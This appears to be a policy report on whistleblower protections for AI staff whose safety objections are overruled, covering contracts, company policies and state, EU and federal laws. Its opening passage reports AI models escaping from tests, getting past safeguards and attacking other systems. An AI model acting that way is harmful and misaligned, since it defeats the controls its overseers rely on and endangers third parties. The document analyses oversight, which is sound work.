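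Suppose there was a 70% chance that better monitoring would have picked up the attack, a 50% chance that staff would then have taken it seriously, and an 80% chance that they would then have stopped it in time. The chance of preventing the attack would be 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 28%. In this invented example, the warning could be worth acting on even though doing so would probably not have prevented the attack.

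OpenAI added safeguards after the attack, but a model got past them in September. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the *Right to Warn* letter, blamed very bad security and careless training, particularly at OpenAI, though he thought other companies were not much better. If careless training made the models prone to breaking out, monitoring would have addressed only part of the problem.

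Columbia raises the same difficulty. Rocha thinks nobody will ever know whether NASA could have saved the crew. His team also focused on the tiles under the shuttle, but the fatal damage was to the panels along the front of the wing. The request for pictures was still a good one, because they might have corrected that mistake.

None of this excuses the executives' reply. They had to decide, without knowing about the attack, whether the extra monitoring was worth the delay. The argument in the emails could have been correct even if no attack had ever happened.

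### A new rule and a new response

After a failure, an organisation can change its rules in a week, but it takes much longer to find out whether the organisation responds differently to the next person who objects.

OpenAI has an official programme that rewards people who report bugs, but its response to two warnings from outside security researchers depended on who dealt with them. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, used the programme to report a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private conversations. He says the report made no progress until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who were all responsive. In July another group, Hacktron, told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the group had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI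 paid the group $6,500.

The table sets out what would separate a changed rule from a changed response.

| Rule or promise | How it could exist and change nothing | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NASA engineers can appeal to the head of the agency | Nobody dares to appeal, or every appeal fails | Some appeals succeed in years without an accident |
| OpenAI will block launches on human judgment | Testers' doubts are discussed and lose to good scores every time | OpenAI delays a launch that scored well and says why |
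| OpenAI has internal channels for safety concerns | Staff hear that the launch date cannot move | Staff get the measure they asked for, or an answer about the risk |

By this standard, the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging, because researchers objected and the company gave up a release. But it came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and its latest safeguards had just failed. Rocha's experience suggests that managers listen best at such times. The researchers may also have had stronger evidence than the two employees who wrote the emails. A similar decision after a year without incidents would be much better evidence that OpenAI had learned.

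The threat of resignations may also have mattered. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. He is an outsider, but his view fits Hirschman's theory that people listen to objectors more when they fear losing them. If OpenAI acted out of that fear, its willingness to listen could fall again once staff are easier to replace.

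### The warnings nobody reviews

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects reviewers as much as anyone else. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed Challenger's boosters, summarises the commission as finding that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. But on the night of the call, the managers had patchy data and a warning from an engineer who could not quantify his concern.

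Hindsight also makes vague warnings look more precise than they were. If staff raise 30 concerns before a launch and one comes true, reviewers will find an email that looks prophetic. The other 29 will look like noise, though they may have seemed just as convincing at the time. Reviewers can guard against this by checking how closely the warning matched the failure. Boisjoly's matched very closely, because he had described how cold would stop the seals from working. The GPT-4o testers had noticed that something was wrong but had not identified it. The OpenAI emails, as the Times describes them, fall somewhere in between.

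A second distortion arises when a company reviews only the launches that caused visible harm. Suppose it overrules 200 objections. In 40 cases the objector is right and the launch has a 5% chance of causing visible harm. In the other 160 the objector is wrong and the chance is 1%. The company should expect 2 harmful launches in the first group and 1.6 in the second. Reviewing only those launches would suggest that the objector was right in about 56% of cases, although the figure for all 200 objections is 20%.

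So reviews after accidents make overruled objectors look better than they are on average. They also miss nearly all of the good warnings, because 38 of the 40 launches in the first group pass without an accident and nobody reviews them. A company that learns only from its accidents may trust objectors too much just after an accident and too little the rest of the time.

The obvious remedy is to review a random sample of overruled objections, regardless of what happened afterwards. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that would suit this work. The team would check how well the company manages risk and report to the board rather than to executives. It could also hear from whistleblowers. Schuett warns that senior managers might still capture such a team, and that its value would depend on whether its members could recognise poor practices.

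Given the numbers above, a random sample of 40 objections would include about eight in which the objector was right, compared with the two that accidents would reveal. The auditors could not always tell which eight, but they could give each file to an expert who did not know how the launch had turned out, and ask whether the reply had dealt with the objection.

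## Contracts, company policies and laws that bear on an overruled objector

Staff whose objection to a release is overruled can take it to a regulator or a reporter. The consequences for them depend on contracts they may have signed years earlier and on laws that mostly date from 2025 and 2026.

### Shares and exit agreements

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights. Employees earn ("vest") a grant gradually, often over four years, and those who leave early normally keep the vested part and forfeit the rest. For example, a researcher who leaves halfway through a $4 million grant keeps $2 million and forfeits $2 million, which may be several years' salary. She forfeits the same amount if the company instead dismisses her for objecting.

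*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity that had already vested, a practice that became public in May 2024. A non-disclosure agreement covers confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is based on public facts. OpenAI's non-disparagement terms had no end date. Under such terms, the researcher could have disclosed nothing confidential and still lost the vested $2 million for telling an interviewer that a launch was a mistake.

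Daniel Kokotajlo, later an organiser of the *Right to Warn* letter, refused to sign OpenAI's agreement even though nearly $2 million of his vested equity was at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. The people who did sign are harder to count because the agreement discouraged them from explaining their silence.

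A second dispute followed in July 2024, when insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. The agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

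Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another company could still propose the same terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk being sued. OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that it uses non-disparagement clauses only where it and an individual have agreed not to criticise each other, and that its confidentiality clauses exempt reports to regulators. The exception for mutual agreements could matter, because a company is most likely to want one with someone who leaves on bad terms.

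Contracts can also restrict people long after they leave. Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. On stage in London in late 2025, she made a show of sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. She was not objecting to an AI release, but AI staff who saw this could reasonably check their own contracts for similar restrictions.

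At least one AI company has also put legal pressure on outside campaigners, rather than employees, according to Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative. He told Transformer that the company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. His is the only account of the letter.

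### What the companies' own policies promise

The Future of Life Institute also asked five companies about their whistleblowing policies. Z.ai declined to answer. The table gives some of the other four companies' answers. These describe what the policies contain but do not show how well they work.

| Question | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No | No, at the time | The code of conduct is, but several internal policies are not |
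| Does it cover breaches of the company's safety framework? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover credible safety concerns that break no policy? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover misleading statements about AI capabilities? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, but with no technical safeguards specified | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards |
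| Does it protect reports to outsiders? | Yes, "broadly" | Only reports to a competent regulator | Yes, "broadly" | Yes, "broadly" |

The written policies of three of the four companies cover a disagreement about a release if it amounts to a credible safety concern. They also cover pressure to compromise safety standards. At xAI, the fourth company, the objector would have to allege that the company broke the law.

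OpenAI's promise to protect reports to outsiders does not clearly cover reports to journalists. The Institute's question gave journalists as an example of an outside party, and OpenAI chose the broadest answer, but its note to that answer mentions only government agencies that enforce laws. An employee would be unwise to rely on the promise when talking to a reporter.

The policies also give an overruled objector little right to a second opinion. Two companies said they set no deadlines for replying. A third said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and lets people go to the board or a regulator if it misses a deadline. That right doesn't help an objector who gets an answer on time but thinks it is wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent procedure does let people appeal against the decision itself.

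All four companies said that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Transformer is more sceptical about OpenAI, where reports go through the legal team that would also defend the company against the reporter. It adds that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will. None of the four said that its policy specifies remedies, such as reinstatement or compensation, for people who suffer retaliation.

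AIWI counts only OpenAI's whistleblowing policy as properly public. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its own, but AIWI's ratings still list Anthropic's policy as private. No AI company in the ratings publishes what happens to reports, although AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on the reports they received. A policy may also do little to help staff if they can't easily consult it. One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took their company's whistleblowing training.

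### An evaluator whose tests were cut short

A hypothetical case shows what the laws add. An evaluator at a large AI company in California tests models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Early in 2027, she tells her manager that the company has cut a four-week test to two weeks. An executive overrules her and explains why, and the model goes on sale. A month later, she wants to tell a regulator and then a journalist.

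| Law | Status | What she must reasonably believe | Is a report to a regulator protected? | Is an interview with a journalist protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | There is a danger of catastrophe, or the company broke SB 53 | Yes, if she goes to the state attorney general or a federal authority | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | The company broke the law | Yes | No |
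| EU Whistleblower Directive (if she works in the EU) | In force | The company broke EU law | Yes | Usually only if a regulator has failed to act, or the danger is imminent |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in August 2026 | The company broke federal law, or failed to respond appropriately to a danger | Yes | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects only "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who evaluates those risks qualifies, but an engineer who happens to find a problem in someone else's product, as Shane Jones did at Microsoft, probably would not. Nor would a contractor, because the Legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before it passed the bill.

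An overruled objector's first objection may already have been a protected report, because SB 53 covers disclosures to a manager as well as to the authorities. That depends on whether she had reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company had violated the act. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

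The first route is hard to use for someone who complains that tests were too short. She knows only that the company stopped testing before finding out whether the model could cripple a power grid. To point to a specific danger, she may need the results of the tests that nobody ran. Rodney Rocha's team faced the same problem over Columbia. Her case would be much stronger if the model had already completed most of an attack when the tests stopped.

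The second route is easier if the company made precise promises, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. She is reporting a breach of state law if the framework promised four weeks of tests, but only a difference of judgment if it promised "appropriate" tests. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. If that summary implied that the full tests had taken place, the company may have committed a further breach, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

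### What the company's answer changes

SB 53 still protects her if the executive gives reasons for refusing. She need not have raised the problem internally first, and she can contact the attorney general without waiting. But the protection depends on what she has reasonable cause to believe, so a good answer can weaken her position. If the executive showed her that an outside laboratory had already run the missing tests, she would find it harder to claim that she still believed the danger was real, but an explanation about a competitor's launch date would give her no reason to change her mind.

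SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action taken. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

An overruled evaluator can therefore submit the same objection through the channel and expect it to reach the board, even if the executive who overruled her would rather it didn't. The Challenger engineers had no such route to the officials who made the final decision to launch. However, a quarter is long enough that the directors may first read about the tests weeks after the release. Her anonymity would also be weak, because everyone involved would remember who had made the same argument a month before.

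A company can apparently meet its duty to send updates by replying, "We investigated and decided to take no action." The act sets no standard for whether the company should have acted, but it leaves the evaluator free to take the matter elsewhere.

The act's protection depends on where an overruled objector reports her concerns. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, her own superiors and certain colleagues, but not to California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that agency collects reports of AI safety incidents. Labor Code 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, might protect her for reporting there, but only if she reported a violation.

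Section 1102.5 matters more for her colleagues. According to Bullock and Arnold, it protects only disclosures about breaches of law, which made it a poor fit for most AI risks in 2025. SB 53 has partly changed this by making it illegal for a company not to follow its own framework. Under the act, employees outside its narrow definition can still use section 1102.5 to report violations of it. A product engineer might therefore be protected if she reported that the company had skipped a promised test, but she would not be protected if she reported only that the promised tests were too weak.

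### When she calls the journalist

Neither California law protects an employee for speaking to a reporter. If the company dismisses her for it, she can't rely on SB 53, even if everything she said was true and she had told the attorney general the same thing a week earlier.

The interview could also weaken her protection for the earlier report. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than it was for the dissenters at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An employee has to show only that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Disclosing confidential test results to a newspaper may give the company such a reason.

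The act gives some protection to an employee who stays within the permitted channels. A court can order the company to stop retaliating before the case ends, and in deciding whether to do so it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The legislators evidently accepted that punishing one objector can silence several colleagues, as Morrison and Milliken predicted. An employee who wins can also recover reasonable legal fees.

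SB 53 also covers exit agreements. A developer may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, so OpenAI could not use its 2024 terms today to stop the evaluator from making such a disclosure to the attorney general. But the act does not generally ban non-disparagement agreements, so a contract could still forbid her to criticise the launch in public.

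### Three other states

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The amended version drops the whistleblower section entirely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

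The amendment also removed the original act's ban on large developers deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". An evaluator who argued that a launch was too dangerous would have been alleging a breach of law under that ban, but now she is mostly disagreeing with a business decision. She may still have some protection in New York, since Sayidali and colleagues describe it as the exception among states whose general laws mostly protect only reports of legal violations.

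The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines covered employees and catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* describes the Act's confidential reporting channels and its protection for employees who raise AI safety concerns. These provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but companies need not publish and follow a safety framework until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). During 2027, an employee in Chicago therefore could not accuse the company of breaking the Illinois framework rule.

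From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the framework rules and the company's explanation for it. This might help the evaluator more than any right to report, because the auditor should look for the missing two weeks of tests even if the evaluator is afraid to mention them.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) took effect in October 2026 and looks like a weaker version of SB 53. Companies must set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027, but they have to provide only "reasonable updates" instead of the monthly ones SB 53 requires. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a frontier developer, though the state's attorney general can also seek a court order.

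Read literally, the Connecticut act forbids a developer to have a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation for warnings about catastrophic risk, so a company that punished an objector without any such rule might argue that it had complied. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from the Connecticut business association CBIA, describes the act as a plain ban on retaliation, which is probably what legislators intended.

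### If she works in Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and AIWI notes that this includes breaches of the AI Act. To be protected, an evaluator in Paris would have to connect the short tests to a duty under the AI Act. This may be possible because developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

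The directive is the most explicit of these laws about what a company must do for the person who reports a concern. An employer has seven days to acknowledge the report and then up to three months to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. Closing the case can count as a response. A company that rejected the concern would therefore probably meet the duty to give feedback if it had checked whether the reporter was right and gave its honest reasons. A rejection that mentioned only the launch schedule would be easier to challenge, because it would suggest that nobody had checked.

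She could go to a regulator at once, whether or not she had reported internally. In late 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reports about AI companies, according to Transformer. The directive generally protects a public disclosure if a regulator has received the report and failed to take appropriate action in time. It also protects her if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that a regulator would be unlikely to deal with the breach or unable to prevent retaliation. A month after the release, it would usually be too early for her to go to journalists with the directive's protection.

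This seems a sensible compromise because it gives regulators the first chance to act and gives employees another option if regulators don't. American objectors have no such option under SB 53, however long the attorney general takes to act.

### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section against retaliation. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them on 20 August 2026.

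The Senate bill would help the evaluator. It covers employees in any role, independent contractors and people who have left. It has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the company broke a law.

Those words come closer than any state law to describing an overruled objection. They also leave room for dispute over whether the company responded appropriately. If the executive accepted that the model might help attackers, added monitoring and launched on time, he and the evaluator would disagree about whether that was enough. She would not have to prove him wrong, because the bill protects reports of conduct that she reasonably believes to be a violation. But she would still have to identify a danger, and short tests may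 leave her with only a suspicion.

Under the bill, a dismissed employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Successful claimants would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages. For a researcher on $300,000 who spends two years out of work, the doubled pay would come to $1.2 million before interest. The bill doesn't mention equity, so she would have to recover her lost $2 million in equity as damages. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights, including by requiring arbitration first.

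Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out some of the best witnesses, including evaluators contracted to test models. This is probably because outside testers are employed by the testing firm, while the company with a motive to retaliate is the AI developer. They also identify a gap for employees who report breaches of state AI law, because the bill counts only federal violations. A company's failure to follow its own framework is illegal in California, but reporting it would not be protected unless the failure also involved a substantial and specific danger.

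A federal law could also leave some people worse off. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley, and California's SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its anonymous channel, the evaluator might gain double back pay but lose her route to the board.

### How far should protection go?

Most of the public disputes would fall outside SB 53. Bard's wrong answers, Copilot Designer's offensive images and OpenAI's plan for erotic chats did not risk killing 50 people in one incident. The staff who complained about GPT-4o's rushed tests for catastrophic risks come closest to being covered, but they spoke to a newspaper.

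Bullock and Arnold argue for protecting reports of serious danger even when nobody has broken a law, because the law lags behind new technology. They imagine a company that finds its model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could bypass, and publicly misrepresents its test results. When they wrote in 2025, it was doubtful whether an employee who told the government would have any protection.

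SB 53 now offers limited help in that case. The attacks in the example would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Unless the employee could foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, her best argument would be that the company had lied about following its framework. If it had told the truth about a dangerous launch, she might have no protection, which seems backwards.

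A broader rule has precedents in the protections for US government employees who report substantial and specific dangers and for railway workers who report hazardous conditions. Bullock and Arnold add that protecting whistleblowers places little burden on companies, because they can comply by not retaliating. That is true of the federal bill but less so of the state laws, which also require reporting channels, notices and updates. CBIA objected to adding such duties for AI companies when Connecticut already had strong general protections.

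The most obvious argument against broad protection is that a researcher who knows how a company trains its models could pass trade secrets to a competitor and call it a safety report. A truthful account of how to get past a model's safeguards could also help an attacker. Both arguments are strong against protecting disclosures to anyone at all, but much weaker against protecting confidential reports to a regulator. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and its officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report to another part of government.

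A harder objection is that people could recast ordinary disagreements as reports of danger. Almost every launch of a powerful model involves someone who would have tested it for longer. If using the right words gives each of them legal protection, managers may hesitate to reassign or dismiss an underperforming employee who has recently objected. They may also stop explaining their decisions, because a frank written answer could become evidence that they knew about a danger. The protection would not be worth losing those explanations, which seem to matter a lot to people who are overruled.

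Regulators would also be affected. If all 200 objectors in the earlier invented example wrote to the same office, four in five would be mistaken, and the office might lack the expertise to tell which.

These are good reasons to limit what protection gives people, but weaker reasons to deny it. Protection only lets an evaluator tell an official about a launch without losing her job. She can't stop the launch, and the official can ignore her. The words "substantial and specific" also exclude many reports. Bullock and Arnold concede that the federal bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the bill might not clearly cover newer risks either, such as AI systems that are unusually good at persuasion.

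On balance, the federal approach looks better than SB 53's very high threshold. It protects warnings about many kinds of danger, but only when they go to a short list of recipients. Adding something like Europe's last resort for cases in which regulators do nothing would improve it further. Many sources already go to journalists as a last resort. The reporter who wrote Transformer's article found that nearly all the whistleblowers he had worked with had first tried an official channel and failed.

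### Do protections make people report?

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these laws makes AI staff more willing to report, and studies of other industries mostly measure other things. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This suggests that internal reports are useful, but it doesn't show that legal protection led anyone to report, and well-run companies may simply attract more reports and break fewer laws.

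AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. Of the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said that their reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the losses. The figures are self-reported and concern financial misconduct, which leaves clearer evidence than a bad judgment about a model does.

The Securities and Exchange Commission has a much better record of attracting reports. It has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012, an average of about $5 million. But it pays people as well as protecting them, and the money may be the main reason they report. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where the law can give them part of the money recovered. Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill offers a reward.

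In the earlier inequality, an outside report with a 25% chance of success, a 20% chance of retaliation and a loss of 150 was worth −5. If a law let people recover a third of that loss on average and changed nothing else, the report would be worth +5, and they would make it. For someone who thought the regulator had only a 10% chance of acting, the report would be worth −10 even with that protection. This suggests that anti-retaliation laws help most when people fear retaliation but still think a report could succeed, and an employee whose company has just overruled her may no longer think so.

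From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports that covered employees have made. The figures will not include people who used only their company's internal channel. A rising total would also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect better protection or more dangerous models. The attorney general could make the figures far more useful by asking everyone who reports whether they had already objected inside the company, and what answer they got.
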